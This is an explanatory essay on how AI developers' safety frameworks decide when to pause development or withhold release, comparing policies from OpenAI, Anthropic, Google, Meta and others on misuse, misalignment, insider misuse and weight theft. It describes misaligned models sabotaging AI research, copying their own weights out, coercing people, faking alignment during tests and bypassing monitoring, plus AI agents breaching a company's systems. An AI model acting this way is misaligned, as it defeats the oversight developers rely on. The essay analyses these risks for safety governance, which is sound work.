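# Where the split between misuse and misalignment in AI halt provisions breaks down

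## What do halt provisions say, and why treat misuse and misalignment differently?

A halt provision is a clause in an AI developer's safety policy that commits the company to stop developing or deploying a model until it meets stated conditions. Companies that build the most capable AI models began publishing such policies in 2023. The policies address two different dangers: that people will use a model to do harm, and that a model will do harm nobody asked for.

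The *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, gives an example of misuse and one of misalignment. In the misuse example, a model could significantly help a person with an undergraduate science degree make and use a chemical or biological weapon. In the misalignment example, a company relies heavily on a model that has extensive access to sensitive assets, so the model could plausibly carry out serious sabotage. Anthropic expects sabotage to matter soonest inside AI companies, where a model might tamper with the training of its successors or with the evidence staff use to judge whether those successors are safe. A company can refuse a would-be weapon maker access to the model, but its own staff have already given the sabotaging model access to sensitive assets.

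The common rule of thumb that follows from that difference is to withhold release when the danger is misuse by people, and to stop development when the danger is the model itself. This rule fits the two examples well enough, but it fits less well when the person who wants the weapon works for the company, when a thief copies the model before release, or when a model is so good at hacking that the skill would help a criminal as much as it would help the model commit sabotage.

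### The terms

A safety framework is a developer's published policy on severe risks, stating what the company will do when its models reach given capabilities. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), most frameworks concentrate on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, on hacking, and on advanced autonomous behaviour, and several developers added sections on misalignment in 2025. A capability threshold is the level of ability that triggers a duty under a framework. One of Anthropic's thresholds, for example, is a model that helps a science graduate build a weapon.

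The duty to halt is usually conditional. Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024) says that if a model has capability X, protections Y must be in place, and that the company will, if necessary, delay "AI deployment and/or development" until they are. The "and/or" leaves open whether the company should delay deployment, development or both, and the rule of thumb is an attempt to settle that.

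Misuse means harm that a person causes by deliberately using an AI model for a harmful end. Misalignment means a model acting on aims, or in ways, that its developer and users did not intend. Kenton, Orr and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) treat the two as separate areas of risk that call for separate technical work. The pairing is older than most of the frameworks. *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (2023) proposed testing whether a model has dangerous capabilities and whether it has a propensity to apply them harmfully. A capable model without that propensity can still help a criminal, but misalignment can do severe harm only if the model has both. A developer therefore cannot tell from a capability test alone which of the two dangers it is facing.

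Weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone with a copy can run and alter the model. External deployment, or release, means making a model available to people outside the developer, whether a few partners or the public. Internal deployment means use by the developer's own staff and systems, including for AI research.

Companies do not always distinguish between those last two. In its first framework, OpenAI defined deployment as releasing a technology for external impact, which excludes internal use. Amazon promises not to deploy models that exceed its risk thresholds without appropriate safeguards, but *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) marks the company down because it is unclear whether that promise covers Amazon's own use. If it does not, Amazon's staff could use such a model without those safeguards and the company would still be keeping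 its promise.

### What a company can stop

"Halt" can refer to at least four separate acts, and each leaves a different part of the danger in place.

| What the company does | What this prevents | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Stops a training run | The model gaining further abilities from that run | Saved copies of the weights, and any use of them |
| Stops internal use | Harm through the work that staff and company systems give the model | Stored weights, which a thief could copy |
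| Withholds release | Harm by outsiders through the company's products | Internal use and stored weights |
| Withdraws a released model | Further harm by outsiders through the company's products | Internal use, stored weights, and any copies that outsiders have downloaded |

The acts also differ in how much they can undo. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, notes in a footnote to *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) that training is much less reversible than use. A company can end the risk from malicious customers of its public service by taking the model off that service, and the risk from internal use by stopping that use. But once the model exists, its weights are worth stealing, and stopping further training doesn't remove the risk of theft. A pause that begins before a model becomes dangerous is therefore much more useful than the same pause begun a month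 afterward.

Deleting the weights goes further than anything in the table. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* uses deletion to illustrate how frameworks differ, since some commitments extend to it and others only to pausing development. Each act also has milder versions. In 2023, OpenAI allowed that releasing a risky model only to trusted parties might be enough protection, and its rule against further development exempted work that improves safety.

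### The reasoning behind the rule

Misuse can cause serious harm only when someone has a harmful aim, the model is able to help, and that person has access to it. A developer cannot control how many people have harmful aims, but it has a great deal of control over access. Withholding release shuts out nearly everyone in the world who might misuse the model, including people the developer could never have identified. Kenton and colleagues base their whole approach to misuse on this point. They aim to keep "threat actors" away from dangerous capabilities through security, access restrictions, monitoring, and safeguards in the model itself.

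On this view the company has little reason to stop work, because further training does not make a model more useful to outsiders who cannot reach it. Staff can keep studying the model, build better safeguards, and release it when the safeguards hold. Withholding release also slows development less than stopping work would, which is an advantage, since the Carnegie Endowment paper presents if-then commitments as a way to prepare for risks without slowing new technology unnecessarily.

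Most industries test products before selling them. Manufacturers crash-test cars and check toys for choking hazards at that stage because the danger falls mainly on the buyer. METR agrees that testing before release makes sense for AI to the extent that AI resembles these products, but it objects that a powerful model can endanger the public even while the company only possesses it or uses it internally.

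Misalignment is the clearest example of this. A misaligned model can cause harm without a malicious customer if it is running and has what the field calls affordances, which are things its surroundings let it do, such as run code, reach the internet or spend money. It may have many of these inside an AI company. According to METR, such a model could try to sabotage AI research there, copy its own weights off the company's hardware, and win human supporters by persuasion or coercion. Withholding release would not prevent any of this, and some of it could begin during training.

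A further argument for stopping development in particular is that developers can detect and correct certain problems only during training, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison of twelve companies' frameworks. Its example is deceptive alignment, where a model behaves well under observation while secretly pursuing other aims. If staff look for the problem only after training, the model may have learned to behave well in their tests.

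However, this half of the argument only loosely supports a halt to development. A misaligned model can't sabotage anything while it sits in storage with nobody running it. The argument most directly supports ending internal use of the model and any training that gives it room to act or makes it harder to examine. "Halt development" is a rough label for both, since a company could stop training a model while hundreds of its engineers kept working with the last saved version.

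The split between halting deployment for misuse and halting development for misalignment is not clean even in METR's own account of why companies make these promises. METR explains that halting deployment keeps third parties from exploiting capabilities for which safeguards are missing or too weak. It gives deceptive alignment as one reason for halting development. The other is that continued training becomes hazardous when the company cannot protect the weights from theft, which is partly a concern about misuse because a person who steals weights to do harm is a misuser.

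### What the rule takes for granted

The argument goes through only on four assumptions.

1. Everyone who might misuse the model is outside the company. If an employee or an executive would misuse it, withholding release leaves that person's access exactly as it was.

2. The weights stay where the company put them. Theft gives an outsider the access that the company meant to refuse, usually without the safeguards that would have come with a public product.

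3. Release adds little to what a misaligned model can do. The rule treats the model as about equally dangerous wherever it runs, so that holding back release gains almost nothing. If release brings many more copies, more tools and less supervision, then holding it back is a real protection against misalignment as well.

4. Each dangerous capability belongs to one category, so that a test result tells the company which response to choose.

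None of these is obviously true. For release, even the direction of the effect is disputed. *Beware delaying public deployment* argues that public release may reduce the risk from misalignment, partly because outsiders can see what the models can do. It also discusses the objection that release increases the risk of catastrophic misuse. If release does reduce the risk from misalignment, a company that withholds a model to guard against misuse could be increasing that risk.

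OpenAI's first framework contains a counterexample to the last assumption. It tracked "model autonomy", a model's ability to carry out long chains of actions by itself, for two reasons. Autonomy lets people run large-scale misuse that can evade attempts to shut it down, and a model needs autonomy to copy itself out of the company's control. A high score on an autonomy test therefore triggers both halves of the rule.

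If these assumptions fail, the appropriate responses change. If insiders or thieves can do serious harm with an unreleased model, misuse is sometimes a reason to stop development. If release greatly extends what a misaligned model can do, misalignment is a reason to restrict release, perhaps before it is a reason to stop development. If one capability contributes to both dangers, the category of risk no longer determines the response, so a developer has to decide on some other basis.

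### Where the two kinds of halt come from

Both kinds date from the last four months of 2023. Anthropic published the first framework that September. ARC Evals, since renamed METR, helped write it, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Scaling AI Safely*. Anthropic wrote at the time that its system of safety levels "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its models outgrew its ability to meet its own safety procedures (quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*). Anthropic also distinguished the risks of deploying a model from the risks of merely holding one.

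In October 2023, before hosting an international summit on AI safety, the UK government published *Emerging Processes for Frontier AI Safety*, a catalogue of practices, none of them mandatory, that companies were using or researchers had proposed. It advises developers to prepare to "pause training runs or reduce access to deployed models" if a model reaches a risk threshold before the agreed protections are ready, so it covers both kinds of halt. It also lists stages at which protections might be necessary: continued training, small-scale use such as internal use, large-scale release, the addition of tools or internet access, and finally irreversible steps such as publishing the weights. It warns that some models may be dangerous merely to possess, because a bad actor might obtain the weights, while others may pose significant risk only after wide or irreversible release.

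OpenAI followed in December with its *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023), which has one rule headed "Restricting deployment" and another headed "Restricting development". OpenAI scored each model as low, medium, high or critical in four areas: hacking, weapons of mass destruction, persuasion and autonomy. It scored the model once without safeguards and once with them. With safeguards in place, a model had to score medium or below for OpenAI to deploy it, and high or below for OpenAI to develop it further.

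The document ends with two invented scenarios that illustrate the rules. In one, a newly trained model reaches "high" in persuasion, so OpenAI holds back deployment until safeguards bring the score down, and tightens security to prevent theft of the model by, for example, foreign disinformation groups. In the other, staff forecast that a model will reach "critical" in hacking within six months, and OpenAI stops training it until adequate safeguards exist.

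The hacking scenario does not follow the rule of thumb. OpenAI described its hacking category in terms of people using the model to attack computer systems, which is misuse, yet the response is to stop development. In all four areas, severity determined which of the two halts applied. OpenAI added an alignment requirement at the top of the scale, where it wanted dependable evidence that a model would not start critically dangerous tasks without explicit instruction. The UK government distinguished models that are dangerous to possess from models that are dangerous to spread, rather than assigning one kind of halt to misuse and the other to misalignment.

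By December 2025, METR had found conditions for halting deployment in nine of the twelve frameworks and conditions for halting development in eight. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, G42 and Microsoft had both. Amazon, Naver and xAI had conditions only for halting deployment, Magic and NVIDIA had them only for halting development, and Cohere had neither.

### Anthropic's change of February 2026

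Those totals were soon out of date. On 24 February 2026 Anthropic rewrote its framework and dropped its commitment to pause. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by Williams and Freund, quotes the old policy's public commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without adequate protections. The new policy has no such language. Anthropic now lists what it thinks the whole industry should do at each threshold, and separately what it will do itself whatever others do. It writes that it "cannot commit to following" the industry recommendations "unilaterally".

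Its main reason is competition. Anthropic argues that if one developer paused while others went ahead with weak protections, the least careful companies would set the pace and the careful ones would lose their ability to do safety research. Another reason applies to halt provisions in general. When announcing the new policy, Anthropic (2026) reported that capability thresholds had turned out to be far more ambiguous than it expected. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer make a strong case that the risk was low, but the tests did not show that the risk was high either. A lengthy laboratory trial did not settle the question. A promise to halt at a threshold is hard to apply when nobody can tell whether a model has reached it. Williams and Freund, who work at the research organisation GovAI, also note that a company that must pause once it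 declares a threshold reached has a reason not to declare it.

People dispute how firm the old promise was. The first version let Anthropic loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless rival being close to causing a global catastrophe. The next version widened the exception to cover any developer about to pass one of the thresholds without equivalent protections. Williams and Freund conclude that the commitment was always conditional, and say they had already thought an actual pause unlikely. They still think that dropping it makes Anthropic more likely to deploy a model with unacceptable risks, because breaking an explicit promise would have hurt its public reputation more. On balance, they prefer candour to a commitment the company would not keep. Anthropic kept its existing protections and also committed to publishing regular reports on the risks of its models,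 including some it uses only internally.

Halt provisions are therefore better evidence of how a company thinks it should respond to a danger than of how it will respond. Companies wrote most of them voluntarily and can rewrite them. In April 2026, Anthropic (2026) clarified in its policy that it remains free to pause development whenever it deems a pause appropriate.

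## Do the published frameworks keep to the split?

Under the rule of thumb, a misuse threshold would restrict release but not work inside the company, and a misalignment threshold would stop development. Four large developers have published frameworks detailed enough to check against this rule: OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (version 3.4, in force since July 2026), Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), and Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* (April 2026). All four follow the rule in part by distinguishing harm by malicious people from harm by the model itself, but none reserves a halt to development for misalignment.

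The table lists the frameworks' thresholds. "Security" means measures that keep people from stealing or altering the weights. A safety case is a structured, evidence-based argument that a system is safe enough in a stated setting. The Anthropic rows list the company's recommendations for the industry, not its own promises.

| Framework and level | Category | Trigger | Before external release | During internal use | Does development halt? |
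|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, High | Biology and chemistry | Gives a novice meaningful help in making a known threat | Misuse safeguards | Security | No |
| OpenAI, High | Hacking | Automates attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or the discovery and exploitation of useful flaws | Misuse safeguards | Security; misalignment safeguards if use is large-scale | No |
| OpenAI, High | AI self-improvement | Equals a strong mid-career engineering assistant for every OpenAI researcher | Nothing listed beyond security | Security | No |
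| OpenAI, Critical | Biology and chemistry | Enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or makes a biological threat without human help | Standard not yet specified | Standard not yet specified | Yes, until OpenAI specifies the standard |
| OpenAI, Critical | Hacking | Finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems unaided, or runs novel attacks given only a broad goal | Standard not yet specified | Standard not yet specified | Yes, until OpenAI specifies the standard |
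| OpenAI, Critical | AI self-improvement | Fully automates AI research | Standard not yet specified | Standard not yet specified | Yes, until OpenAI specifies the standard |
| Anthropic | Known chemical and biological weapons | Significantly helps people with basic technical training | Strong case that individuals and small teams gain little from the product | Precautions against opportunistic theft | No |
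| Anthropic | New chemical and biological weapons | Stands in for scarce world-class specialists | The same case, extended to well-resourced teams | Security against well-resourced thieves | No |
| Anthropic | Misalignment in high-stakes settings | Heavy reliance, wide access and some capacity for subterfuge make grave sabotage plausible | Strong case against sabotage, if the outside use is high-stakes | Restricted access, code review, monitoring | No |
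| Anthropic | Automated research | Replaces the research staff, or dramatically accelerates AI progress | Strong case covering even state-backed users | Controls on all staff, and a stricter case against sabotage | Only under conditions about competitors |
| Google, misuse levels | Weapons, hacking, manipulation | Adds expected harm on a severe scale (for weapons, also a lower level) | Misuse safeguards; a safety case at the critical levels | Security | Only by implication, if security is inadequate |
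| Google, tracked level | Misalignment | Has enough stealth and awareness of its setting that Google cannot rule out a serious loss of human control | Misalignment safeguards, or evidence that the model lacks harmful tendencies | The same, for high-risk use | Only by implication, if security is inadequate |
| Google, critical levels | Automated AI research | Substantially accelerates AI progress, or can do the whole job of a research team | Safeguards and a safety case | The same, for high-risk use | Only by implication, if security is inadequate |
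| Meta, High | Hacking, weapons, loss of control | Deployment could substantially contribute to a catastrophic scenario | Safeguards that cut the risk to moderate | Security; Meta counts internal use as a form of deployment | No |
| Meta, Critical | Hacking, weapons, loss of control | Continued development could do the same, or deployment could uniquely enable a scenario and Meta cannot reduce the risk | Safeguards that cut the risk to moderate | Tighter limits on access to the weights | Yes, unless safeguards make the risk acceptable |

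### What stops development

OpenAI bases the decision to halt development on a capability's level, regardless of its category, as it did in its 2023 framework. A High capability significantly increases the risk from an existing route to severe harm, which OpenAI defines as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A Critical capability creates a kind of threat with no ready precedent. If a capability in biology, hacking or self-improvement reaches Critical, OpenAI must "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard.

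The biology entry departs furthest from the rule of thumb. A model can reach Critical by enabling an expert to develop a pathogen as dangerous as the worst known ones. That is misuse, yet the response is the same as for a model that can automate AI research. OpenAI's reason is that this ability could cause millions of deaths if it spread, and society has few protections against it.

Read literally, the halt applies only until OpenAI has written the standard down. After that, a separate passage requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk during development. In April 2025, OpenAI expected to update the framework before any of its models reached Critical. The update was still a plan in August 2026, according to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). Two weeks later, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* placed a model at Critical for hacking.

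Meta also sets its levels by severity. The same High and Critical levels apply to hacking, chemical and biological weapons, and loss of control. Loss of control means that people can no longer direct, modify, contain or shut down an AI system and have no feasible way to regain that ability. A model reaches Critical if merely continuing to develop it could substantially contribute to a catastrophe. For chemical and biological weapons, Meta lists theft of the weights, internal use and the model's own autonomy as ways this could happen before full deployment.

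Meta gives a practical reason why work might have to stop. Protecting a Critical model could require strict limits on who can access the weights, and Meta considers such limits "functionally incompatible with continued active development" because development needs a larger team to work with the model. This argument doesn't depend on misalignment, since it would also apply to a model that did exactly what its users told it and was very good at designing pathogens.

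In Meta's first framework, published in February 2025, the response to Critical risk was "Stop". The 2026 version changed this to "Develop with Mitigations", which lets work continue if Meta has put safeguards in place and confirmed that they reduce the risk to moderate or lower. The main test for the upper risk levels used to be whether a model would "uniquely enable" a scenario. Now a substantial contribution is usually enough, so more models may reach Critical.

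Google's framework comes closest to the split in its organisation, with one chapter on misuse and another on automated AI research and misalignment. But neither chapter makes a lack of safeguards on use a reason to stop training. For misuse, Google requires those safeguards "only for external deployment, not internal deployment or further development". For automated research and misalignment, it also requires them for high-risk internal use, but still not for further development. Google could therefore keep training a model that had crossed its misalignment threshold before those safeguards were ready, which is the reverse of the rule of thumb.

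Poor security could hold up development at Google, because the company accepts the risk of further development only if it judges the protection of the model's weights adequate. This condition covers both misuse and misalignment, but it is flexible. Google can meet it by matching the security that other companies give to similar models, or by deciding that the benefits of publishing the weights outweigh the risks. METR relied on an earlier version of Google's passage on acceptable risk when it counted Google DeepMind among the companies with conditions for halting development, and it quoted the same passage as a condition for halting deployment.

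Anthropic's table of thresholds includes no halt, but in an appendix Anthropic promises to delay under conditions that mostly concern competitors. They apply only when Anthropic has a model that crosses its automated-research threshold or, in one case, is about to have one. If Anthropic also has clear evidence that nobody else will soon have such a model, it will delay until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can already make that argument, it will delay until its own protections are at least as good as theirs.

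In both cases Anthropic would delay development and deployment together, as needed, so the rule of thumb doesn't help choose between them. A model that helps people make biological weapons, or one that is misaligned, triggers neither promise unless it also crosses the research threshold. Anthropic could still choose to pause over such a model, but it has not promised to.

### Which safeguards apply inside the company

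The split describes safeguards better than it describes halts. Google explains in a footnote that its safeguards for misuse and for automated research differ "because of differences in which deployment could lead to severe harm". Meta similarly expects catastrophes from hacking and weapons to come mainly from hostile use of released models, but thinks loss of control may be about as likely with any kind of deployment, including internal use. The rule of thumb rests on this reasoning, but Google and Meta use the reasoning to decide where safeguards belong.

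These texts also treat misalignment as a concern beyond internal use. Google wants its misalignment safeguards in place before external release as well as before high-risk internal use. Its threshold depends on a model's situational awareness (its ability to find and use relevant facts about the setting in which it runs) and its stealth (its ability to get around basic oversight). Once a model has enough of both, Google reassesses the risk periodically and may add protections such as monitoring the model's written reasoning. It can also accept the risk without them if it judges the model very unlikely to have harmful tendencies.

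OpenAI's framework has no separate category for misalignment. At the High level, it lists misalignment safeguards only under hacking, and only for large-scale internal deployment. OpenAI explains that a model that can both hack and act for long periods without direction might bypass the isolation and monitoring the company relies on. The company could then lose its ability to track and reduce every other risk.

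Zach Stein-Perlman, a critic of AI companies' safety policies, objected to this arrangement in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*. He welcomed the attention to misalignment during internal use, which he called much better than the single sentence on alignment in the 2023 framework. But he pointed out that only hacking clearly triggers the safeguards, and he was unsure whether hacking ability alone is enough or the model must also be capable of long-range autonomy.

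The text mostly supports him, with a complication that he acknowledged. OpenAI includes long-range autonomy in a second list of capabilities that it is still studying. The entry calls for a report on misalignment safeguards if a model is at High or Critical in *any* tracked category, including biology and self-improvement. However, OpenAI labels this a "potential response" and has put off deciding how autonomy should affect its safeguards for internal and external deployment. The objection is weaker at Critical, where OpenAI says its approach must withstand both malicious people and misaligned models.

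The gap matters most for self-improvement. A model at High in that category would do as much for every OpenAI researcher as a capable engineer, and the only listed response is security. Security controls are largely meant to stop theft and tampering. They offer less protection against a model that sabotages code it has permission to write, and Anthropic expects sabotage to matter first in AI companies' own research. Stein-Perlman tentatively wanted misalignment safeguards for internal use at this level. OpenAI treats the level as an early sign that self-improvement may be starting to speed up, and as a deadline for progress on safety research and security. That could justify lighter safeguards than at Critical, but it doesn't explain why hacking ability calls for misalignment safeguards at High while research ability does not.

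Stein-Perlman also argued that the safeguards commit OpenAI to little even where they apply. The standard is to "sufficiently minimize" the risk, and OpenAI does not say how sure it must be. One way to meet the standard is to show that a model has displayed few signs of deception or scheming (secretly pursuing its own aims). He argued that behavioural tests cannot provide strong evidence here, since a scheming model might take catastrophic actions so rarely that none occur during testing. If he is right, a company could satisfy a condition on internal use without ruling out the danger it is meant to address.

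OpenAI's later steps partly meet the objection. In May 2026 it published the *Frontier Governance Framework*, a companion document showing how its practices fit new legal requirements. The document assesses loss of control alongside weapons and hacking, although OpenAI (2026) said that the Preparedness Framework remained the foundation of its approach. By August, OpenAI required monitoring for all evaluations and reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) in which models used tools, if the models were at least as capable as one it calls Sol. Because this rule is based on general capability and access to tools, it can apply before a model reaches a hacking threshold.

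OpenAI was also extending its requirements to training. In September 2026, its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any reinforcement learning run on a frontier model. OpenAI offered this as an early guideline and was still working on a framework to make it regular practice. Two months later, *Managing frontier AI risk* arranged the company's safeguards by stage: containment during research, alignment tests and close monitoring during internal deployment, and protection against both "misuse and misalignment at scale" on external release.

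Anthropic had already made how a model is used part of the trigger. The first column of its table is headed "Capability or usage threshold", and the misalignment row depends on both. That row requires heavy reliance on the model, wide access, and a moderate capacity for independent action and subterfuge. Only the last is an ability of the model, so the same model could fall below the threshold as a public chatbot and above it when it writes much of a company's training code.

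A company could therefore bring a model back under this threshold by taking away some of its access, without halting its development or withdrawing it from the public. Anthropic recommends measures of this kind, including compartments that limit what a model can reach, code review, and monitoring. It also suggests providing evidence that the model cannot commit sabotage unnoticed or has no tendency to deceive. Its plan for itself is less specific. In its regular reports, it will describe its models' abilities and tendencies, its monitoring, and the overall risk. It expects to meet the recommendation but does not guarantee that it will. Anthropic adds that the threshold may later apply to systems used within governments, in which case misalignment would be a reason to restrict an external deployment.

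### Theft and insiders in the misuse clauses

None of the four companies relies only on withholding a product to prevent misuse. Google defines misuse to include harm done with stolen as well as deployed models. OpenAI requires security controls at High in all three categories while a model is in development. In both of its weapons rows, Anthropic asks developers to show that people will not become significantly more likely to cause catastrophe through the product "or via theft of model weights".

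Anthropic's plans differ most from its recommendations on new chemical and biological weapons. It recommends that the industry protect models that pose this risk at roughly the fourth level of a scale that RAND, a research organisation, devised for securing model weights. Anthropic itself plans to apply protections at least as strong as its existing ones to a wider set of uses, identify the most worrying routes to an attack, and share policy recommendations with governments. This plan does not mention the fourth level. Anthropic does plan ambitious research projects on security, but lists them under automated research.

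The companies mostly put off dealing with malicious insiders until later. Google considers its baseline controls, such as background checks and access restrictions, enough to handle insider misuse at all its current misuse levels. OpenAI lists internal malicious actors among the threats its approach to Critical capabilities must withstand. Anthropic addresses malicious insiders directly only in the automated-research row, where it recommends that even those with the highest level of employee access gain no significant help in causing a catastrophe, and extends the necessary controls to its chief executive.

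An entry in Anthropic's change log shows the reasoning behind such a delay. In May 2025 the company removed sophisticated insiders from the list of attackers that its main security standard had to stop. It argued that the danger from basic help with weapons came from many people using an unguarded model. A jailbreak (a technique for getting around a model's safeguards) was more likely to cause that than theft, and few employees could steal the model anyway. For automated research, the danger it had in mind was generally sabotage by the AI itself. The 2026 recommendation adds malicious people as a source of danger from automated research.

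Anthropic's plan for the automated-research threshold uses one measure against both misuse and misalignment. The company intends to keep central logs of all critical AI development work and have AI search them for concerning behaviour by insiders, "humans as well as AI systems themselves". An engineer who secretly retrains a model and a model that secretly alters its successor's training data might leave similar traces in those logs.

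### The wider field

Smaller developers follow the rule no more closely. METR's December 2025 comparison of twelve frameworks lists the dangers each company covers and the halts each provides for. The halts often differ from those the rule of thumb would predict from the dangers. G42, an Emirati technology company, covered only biological and hacking threats, and Meta's first framework covered only hacking and chemical and biological weapons, yet both provided for stopping development. NVIDIA listed hacking, weapons, manipulation and large-scale discrimination, and METR found a condition only for pausing development.

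Other companies depart from the rule in the opposite direction. METR found three that provided only for halting deployment. Two of them, Naver and xAI, covered loss of control, and the third, Amazon, covered automated AI research. xAI required a system to answer fewer than one in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry before deployment, and to be dishonest less than half the time on MASK, a test of whether models lie. Both limits govern deployment, although the first guards against misuse and the second concerns the model's own conduct.

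Half of the twelve frameworks therefore conflict with the rule on a plain reading. The comparison predates new versions from Anthropic, Google and Meta, and it can't show what any company would do under pressure. But it suggests that the mismatch is not peculiar to OpenAI's drafting.

Some companies drew a clear line, but between deployment safeguards and security rather than between misuse and misalignment. G42 said it would restrict deployment if it could not achieve the necessary deployment safeguards, and pause further development of the model's capabilities if it could not achieve the necessary security. The version of Anthropic's policy that METR compared worked in much the same way. If Anthropic lacked adequate safeguards on use, even temporary ones, it would replace the model with a weaker one. If it lacked adequate security, it would delete the weights and stop training models of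 similar or greater ability.

This division depends on which protection is missing. Withdrawing a product makes up for weak safeguards on it, and stopping training keeps a poorly secured model from becoming more dangerous if stolen. A model that can help build a biological weapon could trigger either halt, depending on whether the product's safeguards or the company's security is weak. Microsoft instead promised to pause both development and deployment if it found a risk it could not sufficiently reduce, whether the risk came from weapons, hacking or advanced autonomy.

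None of the four large developers' current frameworks follows a simple split between misuse and misalignment in saying when the company would stop development. The split is easy to draw from commentary on these policies. If theft is left out of METR's reasons for the two halts, misuse remains as the reason for one and misalignment as the reason for the other. This simplification does explain why Google and Meta pay particular attention to internal use when the danger is the model itself.

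## Can a model be misused if it is never released?

Staff at AI companies use new models for coding, research and testing before any customer has access. Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*, report that OpenAI used GPT-4 internally for about six months before its launch. Anthropic's staff had an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, a model with exceptional hacking ability, from 24 February 2026, six weeks before the company announced it and offered it to only a small group of partners. Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025), in *AI Behind Closed Doors*, expect companies to keep more of their best systems internal, possibly for as long as those systems are in use, because a company that automates its own research gains an advantage over its competitors.

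A model that the public can't reach still has users. An insider, meaning an employee, contractor or executive with legitimate access, can use the model to do harm or tamper with its training so that it secretly serves a particular person or group. A thief can copy the weights and run the model elsewhere.

### Insiders with unrestricted models

Developers usually protect the public version of a model by training it to refuse dangerous requests, filtering user inputs and model outputs, and banning accounts that keep making such requests. Staff may work with versions that lack much of this protection. Delaney and colleagues describe "helpful-only" models, which lack the public product's safety filters, and they think using them substantially increases the potential for misuse.

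Companies have a good reason to keep such versions, because a tester who wants to know whether a model could help someone make a weapon learns little from one that refuses to answer. Anthropic used a helpful-only version of Mythos Preview in a trial of how much AI helps people with virology protocols, comparing its users with people who had an older model and people who had no AI. Such testing is part of why the least restricted form of a model exists, and it requires someone on the staff to have access to that form.

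An insider with a helpful-only model can get help by asking for it, while an outsider who wants the same help must first find a jailbreak and risks a ban with each failed attempt.

How much the insider gains from the model's help depends on what everyone else can already get. Delaney and colleagues would judge internal use against publicly available models and other tools. If the internal model gives negligible extra help with weapons or hacking, a malicious employee could do about as much harm with a public one. This is reassuring when the internal model is a slightly better version of a current product, but much less so when the company has held it back because it is dangerous, since staff then have help that nobody outside can get. The further a model is ahead of public models, the stronger the case for withholding it and the more harm a malicious employee could do with it.

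Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) take this reasoning to its limit in *AI-Enabled Coups*. They argue that senior people in an AI project or a government could gain exclusive access to superhuman abilities in weapons development, strategic planning, persuasion and hacking, and use them to build up power until they could take over a state. Coups have so far needed many people to cooperate, any of whom could refuse. If AI systems did that work, a very small group, or even one person, might be enough. Stix and colleagues similarly worry that power could build up inside an AI company without anyone outside noticing. Both arguments are forecasts about AI that is more capable than people across a wide range of work.

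Withholding release may make this danger worse. *AI-Enabled Coups* proposes, among other remedies, sharing the most capable systems with several parties so that no small group has exclusive access. A company that keeps a model in-house to prevent outsiders from misusing it also gives its own leadership exclusive use of it.

### Stolen weights

A thief who copies a model's weights can run the model on hardware the developer doesn't control. Filters, account bans and monitoring are part of the service the developer runs around the model, so they don't cover the stolen copy. Training builds refusals into the weights themselves, but the thief can remove them with further training. Delaney and colleagues add that thieves could use the model to automate their own AI research. The developer can't take the copy back and may not know it exists.

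Keeping a model unreleased gives limited protection against misuse. Delaney and colleagues judge that an internal model's weights are probably no easier to steal than a public model's, and possibly harder.

The RAND scale that Anthropic's recommendations refer to is the standard way to describe protection against theft. *Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo, Lahav and colleagues at RAND, 2024) sorts attackers by skill, time and money, and defines five security levels by the attackers each would probably stop.

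| Level | Attackers it should stop | Largest effort RAND has in mind |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | One capable person, several days, $1,000 |
| 2 | Professionals looking for an opportunity | One capable person, several weeks, $10,000 |
| 3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Ten experienced professionals, several months, $1 million |
| 4 | Ordinary operations by the leading state hacking agencies | A hundred specialists, a year, $10 million |
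| 5 | The top-priority operations of the most capable states | A thousand specialists, several years, $1 billion |

An attacker at level 4 has ten times the budget of one at level 3, as well as the resources of a state, such as legal cover and the ability to intercept communications. Level 3 includes insiders, but an employee who works for a foreign intelligence service belongs at level 4 or 5 because they have that service's help.

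Anthropic recommends that the industry reach roughly level 4 before models can automate AI research, as it does for models that could help make new kinds of biological weapon. Its own security had not reached that level in early 2026. In a February risk report quoted by Delaney and colleagues, Anthropic wrote that sophisticated insiders remained outside its current standard because "defending against such actors requires security investments beyond what we've currently achieved." A state agency can recruit a company's staff, so a company that can't stop sophisticated insiders can't be confident of stopping a state.

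### Break-ins and leaks in 2026

Three incidents in 2026 tested how well the leading companies control access. None of the companies involved reported that anyone had taken weights.

In October the security start-up Cathedral disclosed that its AI agents had found a way into Anthropic's internal systems in under 12 hours. Four former staff of the US government's Department of Government Efficiency had founded Cathedral months earlier, as Chowdhary reported in *AI Agents Reached Anthropic Systems in Under 12 Hours* (2026). The agents got in through sales, personnel and IT software that Anthropic bought from other companies. They reached salary and job-offer details, meeting transcripts, and Slack messages in which staff discussed the company's advanced models. Anthropic confirmed that Cathedral had entered a limited set of systems, but said the start-up never reached customer conversations,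 source code or model weights.

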